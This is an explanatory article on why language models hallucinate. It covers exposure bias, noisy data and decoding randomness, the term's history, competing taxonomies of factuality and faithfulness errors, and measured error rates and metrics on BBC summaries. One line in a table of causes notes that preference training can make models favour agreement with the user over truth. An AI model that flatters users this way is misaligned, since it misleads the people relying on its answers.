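# The traditional explanations of language model hallucination: noisy data, exposure bias, decoding randomness, and the split between factuality and faithfulness

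## How language models learn and write, and how their errors came to be called hallucinations

A hallucination is fluent text from a language model that is false or unsupported. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and the model names Queen Urraca of Castile, when the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona. This is a factuality error, because the answer conflicts with facts about the world. In the second, a user asks for a summary of a few lines about a friend called Hill, and the model writes about someone called Lucas. Conflicts like this with the text a user supplied are called faithfulness errors.

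Before 2025, survey articles attributed such errors mainly to flaws in the training data, a mismatch between how a model trains and how it later writes, and randomness in the choice of each word. Each explanation concerns a particular step in building or running a model.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes the tokens so far, known as the prefix, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model writes by repeating this step. Zhang and colleagues recount that earlier models of this kind used counts of short word sequences or recurrent neural networks, and that current ones use the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017.

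The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and a model whose weights are $\theta$,

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The chain rule holds for any probability distribution, so splitting up a text's probability this way introduces no error. Errors can enter only through the individual factors. When the model works from a source, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate, every factor is conditioned on the source as well as the prefix.

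Training sets the weights so that the model gives real text the highest possible probability, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice a computer minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". If the model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.6, that token adds about 0.5 to the loss; at a probability of 0.05, it adds about 3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make "Ottawa" more likely after that prefix. If the text had read "Toronto", training would have made "Toronto" more likely in the same way, because the loss does not depend on whether the text is true. If the training text continued this prefix with "Ottawa" nine times in ten and "Toronto" once, the average loss would be lowest when the model gave "Ottawa"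 a probability of 0.9 and "Toronto" 0.1. A model that has learned its data perfectly therefore gives some probability to the data's mistakes.

The prefix in the loss always comes from the training text. If the model would have put "Toronto" in the sixth position, the computer records the loss there and still uses "Ottawa" in the prefix for the seventh. This procedure, called teacher forcing, is convenient because the computer knows every prefix in advance and a Transformer can process all positions of a passage at once. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes it as common practice. A model in use must instead continue from its own earlier tokens, and this difference between training and use is called exposure bias.

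### Pretraining, fine-tuning and decoding

Developers apply this training in stages. The first, pretraining, uses very large amounts of general text, which for recent models means trillions of tokens from the web. The model learns grammar and many facts, and the facts its weights retain are called its parametric knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. For a summarising system, each example pairs a source article with a human-written summary, called the reference. For a chat assistant, each example pairs an instruction with a good response. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a third stage for assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage, a second model learns from human rankings which of two responses people prefer, and developers then adjust the language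 model so that its responses score well with the second model.

"Flawed training data" can mean different things at each of these stages. A summarisation dataset may be flawed because a reference summary mentions a detail the article leaves out, even if that detail is true. In pretraining text, the flaw may be a web page that contains false information.

Decoding turns the trained model's probabilities into text. The model computes the probabilities for the next token, the decoding rule picks a token and adds it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and favours the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-k sampling first discards all but the k most probable tokens, and a setting called temperature flattens or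 sharpens the probabilities before the draw.

With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the Canadian example, sampling produces "Toronto" about one time in ten, and greedy decoding never does. But the most probable text is often poor text. Ji and colleagues recall early findings that strictly pursuing likelihood leads to bland, incoherent or endlessly repetitive output, and developers introduced randomness largely to avoid this. Greedy decoding also doesn't help when the most common continuation in the training text is false.

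### From a compliment to a complaint

The English verb "hallucinate" originally had a meaning close to its current one in AI. *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), a post on the English usage blog Grammarphobia, traces the verb to 1540, when it meant to blunder or be mistaken. The sense of seeing or hearing things that are not there appeared about a century later.

Computer scientists adopted the word at least twice in the 1980s, for nearly opposite purposes. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, an essay on the term's history, traces one use of it to work on text and another to work on images. The text use goes back to Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a Cambridge dissertation submitted in December 1982 about a program that summarised short passages. Tait criticised an earlier program, FRUMP, which matched incoming text against stored expectations and sometimes found its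 expected story "regardless of what the input text actually says". Tait called this the hallucination of matches. According to Pearson, Tait objected mainly that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty and would have done better to produce no analysis at all, which is much the same complaint people make about chatbots today.

In image research, "hallucination" referred to something researchers wanted. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to clean up noisy fingerprint images. The plan was first to build a network that produced clean, fingerprint-like stripes from random input, a stage called "hallucination", and then to modify the network so that, given a real print, it would produce a similar print without the noise.

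*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) brought the term into wider use. Baker and Kanade wanted to sharpen the tiny, blurred faces in surveillance pictures. For each point of the sharper image, their algorithm searched a collection of aligned face photographs for the one that looked most similar around the same spot at low resolution, and copied its pattern of light and dark edges. It then computed the image that best fitted both these edges and the original pixels. From faces of 12 by 16 pixels, it produced images eight times larger in each direction, with eyebrows and lips for which there was little evidence in the input. Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", and they presented this as a strength. The algorithm worked only for faces. On a set of miscellaneous photographs, mostly of outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary interpolation because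 what it had learned about faces didn't help it fill in the missing detail.

Ji and colleagues credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of the term in computer vision, although Mjolsness's thesis used it some fifteen years earlier. They describe well how the term later became negative. Researchers in image captioning and object detection began to call it a hallucination when a system reported an object that was not in the picture. They considered the invented detail a defect because a caption is supposed to describe the picture.

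The same reversal occurred in work on language. Pearson cites the linguist Ben Zimmer, who points to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, and a 2018 paper on machine translation by researchers working with Google. Karpathy's post described models that "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Translation researchers mostly kept the word for drastic failures, where the output has no connection with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers used it more broadly, for any content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and Ji and colleagues adopted this as the standard definition for all text generation.

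The term's meaning broadened again with chatbots. People usually ask a chatbot questions without supplying a source text, so its answers can only be checked against facts about the world. Grammarphobia notes that by January 2023 the *New York Times* was telling readers that AI researchers call the "generation of untruths" hallucination. The surveys then adopted this broader meaning. Huang and colleagues observe that the hallucinations of large models are predominantly factual errors, and Zhang and colleagues count even unverifiable statements about the world as hallucinations, though they concede that others disagree.

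Critics object that calling false statements "hallucinations" implies that they are lapses in a system that otherwise perceives and reports reality. Pearson prefers the image researchers' usage, in which all of the output is hallucinated and some of it happens to be accurate. This usage fits the mathematics above rather well, since the same next-token step produces both true and false sentences. It does not explain why some models err more often than others, or why a model errs more often on some questions than on others. The surveys listed causes to explain these differences.

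### The causes that the surveys listed

Ji and colleagues divided the causes in two. Under data they put source-reference divergence, meaning training pairs whose reference contains information missing from the source. It arises when the builders of a dataset pair up texts by rule of thumb, and also when the task itself invites it, as in casual conversation, where a good reply brings in something new. They mention duplicated examples here as well. Their other heading, training and inference, has four items:

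- *Imperfect representation learning*: the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source, picks up wrong correlations.
- *Erroneous decoding*: the decoder, the part that writes, draws on the wrong portion of the source, or the decoding rule adds randomness.
- *Exposure bias*: the model has trained on true prefixes and must write from its own.
- *Parametric knowledge bias*: the model favours what its weights have stored over what the source states.

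The first version of *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separated training from inference, creating the three-part scheme that later writers repeated, and listed more items under it.

| Stage | Item | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Misinformation and biases | Falsehoods, repeated passages and social stereotypes in the training text |
| Data | Knowledge boundary | Specialist or recent facts that the training text lacks |
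| Data | Knowledge shortcut | Words that often occur together stand in for a fact, as with "Canada" and "Toronto" |
| Data | Knowledge recall failures | The model has met the facts but fails to retrieve rare ones or to combine several |
| Training | Architecture flaw | Prediction runs only from left to right, and attention, the weighting of earlier tokens, thins out over long texts |
| Training | Exposure bias | True prefixes in training, self-written ones in use |
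| Training | Capability misalignment | Fine-tuning examples demand knowledge that the model lacks |
| Training | Belief misalignment | Training on human preferences favours agreement with the user over truth |
| Inference | Sampling randomness | The draw sometimes lands on an improbable token |
| Inference | Insufficient context attention | Nearby words outweigh the source or the instruction |
| Inference | Softmax bottleneck | The final layer cannot express some of the probability distributions that it should |

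The boundaries between the stages are less firm than they look in the table. When Huang and colleagues revised their survey in 2024, they kept the three headings but moved some of the contents. For example, they moved failures of reasoning from data, where they had been classed as a failure to use stored knowledge, to inference, citing the same study as evidence. These failures include the "reversal curse", in which a model that can answer a question put as "A is B" fails when it is put as "B is A". Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also uses three groups, but they are data, model and prompt. All these headings classify problems by where they might enter, without measuring how many errors each one produces.

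Much of the evidence also came from systems unlike a modern chatbot. Ji and colleagues reviewed models for single tasks such as translation, summarisation and dialogue, and left out large general-purpose models. Huang and colleagues had newer material for some entries, especially those on data, where they cited studies of what large models memorise. For exposure bias, though, their evidence of a link to hallucination was chiefly a 2020 study by Wang and Sennrich, which Zhang and colleagues class as task-specific work. Their entry on insufficient attention to context also started from research on translation and summarisation. Such findings may well carry over to chatbots, even though a chatbot trains on a good part of the web rather than on matched sentence pairs, and often receives only a question, without the source text that a translation model always has.

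The most direct way to test each proposed cause of hallucination is to change that cause alone and count the errors again. Decoding is the easiest to isolate, because the same trained model can answer the same questions under greedy decoding and under sampling. Testing the effect of data takes two training runs, one on the original examples and one on a cleaned set. Exposure bias is the hardest to isolate, because a method that trains the model on its own prefixes usually changes the loss as well, and any improvement might come from either change. Ji and colleagues cite one result of this type from Parikh and colleagues, who found that models still hallucinated when their training pairs contained very little divergence. Divergent pairs therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

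## What separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors

A reader checks whether an output is faithful by comparing it with the source, and whether it is factual by comparing it with what people know about the world. An output can pass either check and fail the other. For example, if an article contains a mistake, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful but not factual, while one that corrects it is factual but not faithful.

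Faithfulness is usually easier to check than factuality because the evidence is a single document. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, note that a factuality check may draw on any established fact and on common sense that nobody has fully written down. They also found that researchers often confuse the two terms, so they sorted outputs into four groups by whether they are faithful and whether they are factual. In their example, a document gives the title of the album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, and correcting it to "1989" would make the summary true but unfaithful.

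### Six sentences about a bridge

A slightly longer source shows the remaining combinations. Suppose a tourist leaflet reads:

> The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh. It opened in 1964. The nearby Forth Road Bridge opened in 1890.

The writer has swapped the dates. The railway bridge actually opened in 1890 and the road bridge in 1964. A model that summarises the leaflet might produce any of these sentences.

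| Output | Faithful? | True? | Type of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge carries trains. | Yes | Yes | None |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1964. | Yes | No | None relative to the leaflet |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | No | Yes | Intrinsic |
| The Forth Bridge is a World Heritage Site. | No | Yes | Extrinsic |
| The two bridges opened in the same year. | No | No | Intrinsic |
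| Thomas Telford designed the Forth Bridge. | No | No | Extrinsic |

An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents or contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The claims about the bridge's World Heritage status and its designer are both extrinsic, because the leaflet mentions neither. The bridge does have World Heritage status, but Telford can't have designed it, since he died in 1834. Both labels describe only how a sentence relates to the leaflet, so each appears beside one true sentence and one false one.

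The sentence with 1964 is a factuality error, but comparing it with the leaflet won't reveal this because the leaflet also says 1964. The sentence is still the right output for an archivist cataloguing old leaflets, who wants a summary of what the leaflet says, but it is the wrong one for a tourist, who wants to know that the bridge opened in 1890.

### True additions to a summary

Most later work builds on the definitions in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. By its definition, a summary contains a hallucination if it has a span (a run of words) that the article does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article don't count as hallucinations.

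They then sorted these spans by where the material came from. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A model summarised it with the words "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because the model combined Khan and the office of mayor, both from the article, into a claim that the article does not confirm. Another model wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel is not in the article.

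In their 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues kept both words but applied a different test. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. The two tests agree on all the sentences about the bridge but give opposite answers on the Goldsmith article. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because it contradicts the name in the article, Zac. The claim that Khan was once mayor becomes extrinsic because nothing in the article confirms or contradicts it. Anyone comparing counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from two studies therefore needs to know which test the annotators applied.

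Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination factual if it is true but missing from the source. They state that it may be intrinsic or extrinsic, as the sentences about 1890 and the World Heritage Site illustrate. In their own example, which is extrinsic, a model described the contest as the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right, although the article never gave it, and the journalist who wrote the reference summary had added it too. But the model also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and no Conservative politician of that name exists, so the summary as a whole was not factual. A single label for a whole sentence can hide the fact that it contains both a helpful addition and a harmful one.

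Maynez and colleagues argued that true additions are acceptable when they improve a summary, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this and most of the additions in their own sample were wrong. People draw on what they already know when they summarise a text, and a good match report reflects an understanding of the game. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) took the same side and gave a persuasive example. An article about asylum seekers referred only to "Mr Juncker", and the model's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The first name and title are unfaithful to the article, but most readers would welcome them.

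The argument for strictness is that someone who has only the source can't tell a true addition from a false one. Ji and colleagues agree that true additions can help, but report that most researchers treat them with caution for this reason. They also find that tolerance for additions is low in summarisation and in turning tables of data into text, and higher in casual conversation, where a reply should also be engaging.

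The word "factual" is also ambiguous in this literature. Ji and colleagues point out that Dong and colleagues, in work on correcting summaries, treated the source itself as the fact. In that usage, factuality and faithfulness are the same, and the sentence that dates the Forth Bridge to 1890 is a factual error. Ji and colleagues instead used "fact" to mean world knowledge, as Maynez and colleagues had done. But the source-based usage is common in older work. Several of the "factual consistency" measures that Cao and colleagues review compare a summary only with its article, not with world knowledge.

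### New categories for chatbots

These definitions assume a source, which a chatbot often lacks. Huang and colleagues revised the scheme in 2023 to address this. They made factuality and faithfulness the two main groups, and widened faithfulness to cover the user's instructions and the model's consistency with itself.

| Group | Type | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual inconsistency | The model names Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the Moon |
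| Factuality | Factual fabrication | The model reports that unicorns roamed Atlantis around 10,000 BC |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | A user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question instead |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | A passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and the summary places it in mountain ranges |
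| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8, then concludes that x = 3 |

In the 2025 journal version, Huang and colleagues renamed factual inconsistency "factual contradiction" and divided it into errors about entities and errors about the relations between them. They also divided fabrication into unverifiable claims and overclaims, which present a contestable opinion as generally accepted.

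The claim about Gagarin is clearly a contradiction rather than a fabrication, because a known fact about Neil Armstrong refutes it. The claim about unicorns is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues count it as unverifiable, but most people would call it false. The instruction category uses the word "hallucination" more loosely than the others do, because a model that answers "Paris" instead of translating has stated nothing false and invented nothing.

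The Nile example also shows how much a label depends on the source. Cossio repeats it with a shorter source, which says only that the river originates in Central Africa. The model's claim about the mountains is the same in both surveys, but in Cossio's version it is extrinsic instead of intrinsic because it adds to the source rather than contradicting it.

Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations into input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting. The word "context" can be confusing here, because Huang and colleagues use it for material that the user supplies, while Zhang and colleagues use it for what the model has already written. In their example of a context conflict, a reply about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts with Adam Silver, the commissioner at the time, and then switches to his predecessor, Stern.

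"Conflicting" can also include details that are merely absent from the input. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.1 70B some paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which Japanese temple his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned. They count this as input-conflicting, although under the older definitions it is clearly an extrinsic addition.

They exclude several other faults from the category, including incompleteness, as when a model explains only half the steps for changing a flat tyre. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, lists incompleteness as a type of factual hallucination, so the same unfinished answer would raise the hallucination count only under that survey's scheme.

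### Measuring a model against its training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test suite for hallucination and shares several authors with the 2022 survey, argues that both of these newer schemes confuse hallucination with factuality. In its view, factuality concerns whether a statement is correct, while hallucination concerns whether it agrees with what the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data.

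Under one definition, a hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the user's input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this is wrong, because Paris has hosted the Games since, but it agrees with the training data, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. Now suppose a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually true but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. A description of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist is an extrinsic hallucination, because no training text could have supported it.

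This definition is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a similar position from Augenstein and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that hallucination can be judged using only the evidence the model was supposed to use, without the outside authority needed to judge factuality.

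The drawback is that outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about invented things that no training set could contain. Their definitions also overlap. A summary that adds an unsupported detail fits their definition of intrinsic hallucination, which includes content the input does not support. It also fits the part of their definition of extrinsic hallucination that covers content the input neither supports nor refutes.

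The definition of hallucination also affects whether noisy data counts as a cause. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Huang and colleagues treat false training text as a cause of hallucination. They give the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb because its training text often repeats this misconception, and they call the answer an imitative falsehood. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the answer is false but not a hallucination. False training text could cause hallucinations only indirectly, for instance when conflicting passages lead a model to a claim that none of them contains. Under either definition, false training text makes models say false things.

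The following table applies four of the schemes to the same outputs. Ji and colleagues observed that work on question answering mostly treats world knowledge as the source, so the table does the same for questions without one.

| Output | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the leaflet corrects the date to 1890 | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | Intrinsic |
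| Summary of the leaflet repeats 1964 | Not a hallucination | Factual inconsistency | Fact-conflicting | Not a hallucination |
| Without a source, the model names the wrong mother for Afonso II of Portugal | Intrinsic | Factual inconsistency | Fact-conflicting | Extrinsic, unless some training text supports it |
| After the Paris Games, the model still names Tokyo as the latest host | Intrinsic | Factual inconsistency | Fact-conflicting | Not a hallucination |

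### Cases that are hard to sort

Huang and colleagues classify the algebra example as a faithfulness error because its last step conflicts with the one before. But the step is also false, since 8 divided by 2 is not 3. The answer is inconsistent with the context as well, because x = 3 does not satisfy the user's equation (2 × 3 + 3 is 9, not 11). Suppose the model had made its mistake earlier and written 2x = 6, followed by x = 3. The last step would then follow correctly from the one before, but the final answer would be just as wrong. For problems like this, a user learns more from checking the answer than from choosing among the labels.

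Claims that nobody can verify are harder to classify, and every study needs a rule for them. When Cao and colleagues labelled the names, dates and numbers in summaries, they searched online for any detail missing from the article and marked it as non-factual if they found nothing to confirm or refute it. Zhang and colleagues count unverifiable claims as hallucinations to keep the standard clear, though they give an idea for a research paper as an example of a harmless one. *HAD* (2025), which presents models trained to detect hallucinations, exempts creative fiction from the category of fabrication. Under rules like the one used for the summaries, a true statement about an obscure person is more likely to count as an error than one about a famous person.

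Facts also change. The article about Zac Goldsmith refers to "current mayor Boris Johnson". A summary that repeats the phrase is still faithful to the article, but it stopped being true after the 2016 election. A factuality label therefore needs a date, and the evaluator has to decide whether to use the date of the source, of the model's training or of the question. *A Survey of Large Language Models* counts "outdatedness" as a factual hallucination, but HalluLens does not.

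When a user supplies no source, a response can be unfaithful only to the instruction or to what the model has already written. A wrong answer to a simple question is usually faithful to both. If the developer adds a search tool, the retrieved pages become a source, and all four combinations from the bridge example are possible again.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle such disputes with a single definition. They begin with a model that has read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher in general question answering might accept it as true.

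Their solution is to make evaluators state three things in advance: a reference world $W$ that fixes what is true, a view $V$ that fixes which part of this world the model can see, and a policy $P$ that decides which information prevails in a conflict. The evaluator then breaks the output $y$ into separate claims and gives each claim $c$, made in response to the input $x$, one of three verdicts:

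$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}.$$

An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. The same test checks faithfulness when the reference world is the leaflet, where "opened in 1890" is false, and factuality when the reference world is historical records, where "opened in 1964" is false.

Liu and colleagues present this as a definition that includes all the earlier ones, but it sometimes needs an extra assumption to match them. If the leaflet is the reference world, the claim that Telford designed the bridge is "unknown", since the leaflet does not discuss the designer. An unknown claim is not a hallucination under their rule, although for Maynez and colleagues it is a standard case of one. To get the same result as Maynez and colleagues, the evaluator has to assume that the source is complete, so that anything missing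 from it counts as false. Liu and colleagues state this rule in their own summarisation example. They also admit that general questions come with no complete reference world, and that the choice of policy can be subjective when sources disagree. Their framework requires evaluators to state their assumptions, which would make studies much easier to compare, but people can still disagree about which assumptions are right.

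### What the labels are good for

The distinction is most useful for deciding what to check and what to fix. When a model summarises hospital consultations, the relevant evidence is the transcript, and more medical knowledge won't necessarily make the model keep to it more closely. When a model answers general questions, it needs either better knowledge or a readiness to decline. Bang and colleagues note that declining when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while retrieving documents gives the model additional facts. Liu and colleagues add that a model can improve on tests of faithful summarising and get worse on tests of factual accuracy. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to factuality or faithfulness.

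Neither standard measures how much an error matters. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, imagines a system that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment. If it wrongly reports that the patient's wife was vomiting, the patient's care probably won't be affected. Both sentences are unfaithful and false, and a count of hallucinations gives them equal weight.

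Some researchers also infer causes from the labels. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic hallucinations occur when a model represents the article poorly, and extrinsic ones when it writes as if it had no article. Bang and colleagues similarly link extrinsic hallucinations to gaps in what a model learned during training. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) criticises the split between faithfulness and factuality for confusing the origin of an error with the standard for judging it. In its example, a prompt gives Google's founding year as 2001, and the model answers with the correct year, 1998. This is a problem only for someone who treats the two labels as alternatives, because on the four-way grid the answer is unfaithful and true. The paper's proposed replacement has a similar weakness. It defines extrinsic hallucinations as those due to gaps in knowledge, but a reader cannot tell from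 a false sentence whether the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it.

Liu and colleagues run into this difficulty too. They want to reserve "hallucination" for cases in which a model's picture of the world is wrong, and to exclude those in which training has rewarded it for sounding confident while unsure. However, their formal definition depends only on whether a claim is false, so it includes false claims of both kinds.

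In the bridge leaflet example, the output alone does not show where the date came from. Suppose a model's summary says the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. The model may have overridden the leaflet with a date stored in its weights, or it may have no stored date and have attached the road bridge's date to the wrong bridge. Either way, the sentence is true and the error is labelled "intrinsic". To find out which happened, an experimenter could change the road bridge's date in the leaflet to 1905 and run the model again. If the summary now dates the Forth Bridge to 1905, the model is mixing up the two bridges. If it still gives 1890, the date is coming from the model's weights.

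## How often each kind of error occurs and how it is measured

In a large early study, Maynez and colleagues counted hallucinations by both standards, faithfulness and factuality. Their annotators compared summaries with the original news articles, then looked up the unsupported statements to count how many were true.

### Summaries of 500 BBC articles

The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC stories. Each story's reference summary is the introductory sentence written by its journalist. Maynez and colleagues randomly sampled 500 articles from XSum's test set and collected summaries from four systems. PtGen is a recurrent network that can copy words directly from the article, and TConvS2S is a convolutional network. TranS2S and BERTS2S are similar Transformers, but TranS2S was trained only on XSum, while BERTS2S started from the weights of BERT, a pretrained model.

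Three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries, which included the journalists' references, and marked each hallucinated span as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one of the same words. The table gives percentages of summaries, and a summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

| Writer | Either kind | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithful or true | Faithful |
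|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9 | 73.1 | 7.4 | Not checked | 23.1 |
| BERTS2S | 73.1 | 64.1 | 16.9 | 34.7 | 26.9 |
| PtGen | 75.3 | 63.3 | 19.9 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 71.5 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 21.5 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 25.3 | 20.7 |

The journalists' summaries contained unsupported material about as often as the systems' did, because an introductory sentence often gives details that the rest of the article leaves out. But the systems misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. In another round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether 1,869 unfaithful system summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the systems' unsupported additions (extrinsic hallucinations) were wrong. They presumed the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

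The 90% figure reflects a strict rule. An unfaithful summary counted as true only if all three annotators called it true, and one wrong detail made the whole summary false. Summaries that the annotators disagreed about, or that mixed correct and incorrect additions, therefore counted as erroneous.

The two Transformers, TranS2S and BERTS2S, were trained on the same pairs of articles and summaries, but BERTS2S was faithful more often. Its unfaithful summaries were also true more often, about one in nine compared with one in seventeen for TranS2S. Maynez and colleagues concluded that flaws in the training pairs could not account for all the hallucinations, and they credited the difference to BERTS2S's pretraining.

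### Counting names instead of sentences

Cao and colleagues got a very different result on the same dataset by labelling each entity (a name, date or number) separately. They extracted 2,838 entities from 800 summaries by BART, a newer pretrained model. The source articles supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and 1.9% misrepresented something in the article. Slightly more than half of the unsupported entities were true.

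The choice of unit explains part of the gap between the studies. If a summary contains two additions and each has an even chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time. BART may also have encoded more facts than the older systems. The annotations differ too. Cao and colleagues point out that Maynez's annotators often marked an entire summary as hallucinated when it missed the point of the article, including names that appeared in the article.

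Cao and colleagues then tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. For an entity $e$ in a summary, let $c$ be the rest of the summary and $S$ the article. They had one model estimate how probable the entity was without the article, and another how probable it was with it:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e)=P(e\mid c), \qquad p_{\text{post}}(e)=P(e\mid c,S).$$

They reasoned that if an addition is false, the article should provide little further evidence for it, so the two probabilities should be close. The article about asylum seekers does not contain "Jean-Claude", but it mentions a Mr Juncker in the European Parliament, which makes that first name much more likely. A simple classifier used both probabilities and whether the entity appeared in the article to compare each new case with the 20 most similar labelled ones.

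The classifier judged factuality correctly for 91% of entities, compared with 81% for a baseline that only checked whether the entity's words appeared in the article. The two were almost equal at detecting hallucinations, whether true or false, with 93.1% for the classifier and 92.9% for the baseline. The probabilities were therefore useful mainly for telling which unsupported entities were true.

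### Scoring a text against its source

Human annotation is slow, so Maynez and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could replace it. The usual score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. BERTScore is similar but also credits words with related meanings.

Entailment-based measures compare the summary with the article instead. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. An entailment classifier takes a text and a statement and estimates whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

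Question answering is another way to check a summary against its article. One model generates questions that the summary answers, and another answers them from the article. The summary passes if the article's answers match its own.

The next table shows how closely each score followed the human judgments. A rank correlation of 1 means the score ranked the summaries in the same order as the annotators did, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

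| Automatic score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

ROUGE's poor result isn't surprising, because it rewards similarity to the references, and about three-quarters of those contained unsupported material. Question answering did worse because the questions often missed the error. For example, one system wrote that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the summary and the article both gave the answer "coal".

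Entailment was clearly the best of these scores, though its correlation of 0.431 is only moderate. The classifier had trained on pairs of single sentences, not whole articles. When Maynez and colleagues used it to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. A system can score well by copying the article's opening sentence, which the article always entails, so they recommended using entailment together with a score like ROUGE.

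Large language models now do much of this checking. In the FACTS Grounding test, models respond to a request using a supplied document. Judge models first disqualify any response that does not do what the user asked, which stops a model from scoring well with a safe but useless reply. They then check whether the document supports everything in each remaining response. The final score combines the verdicts of several judge models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

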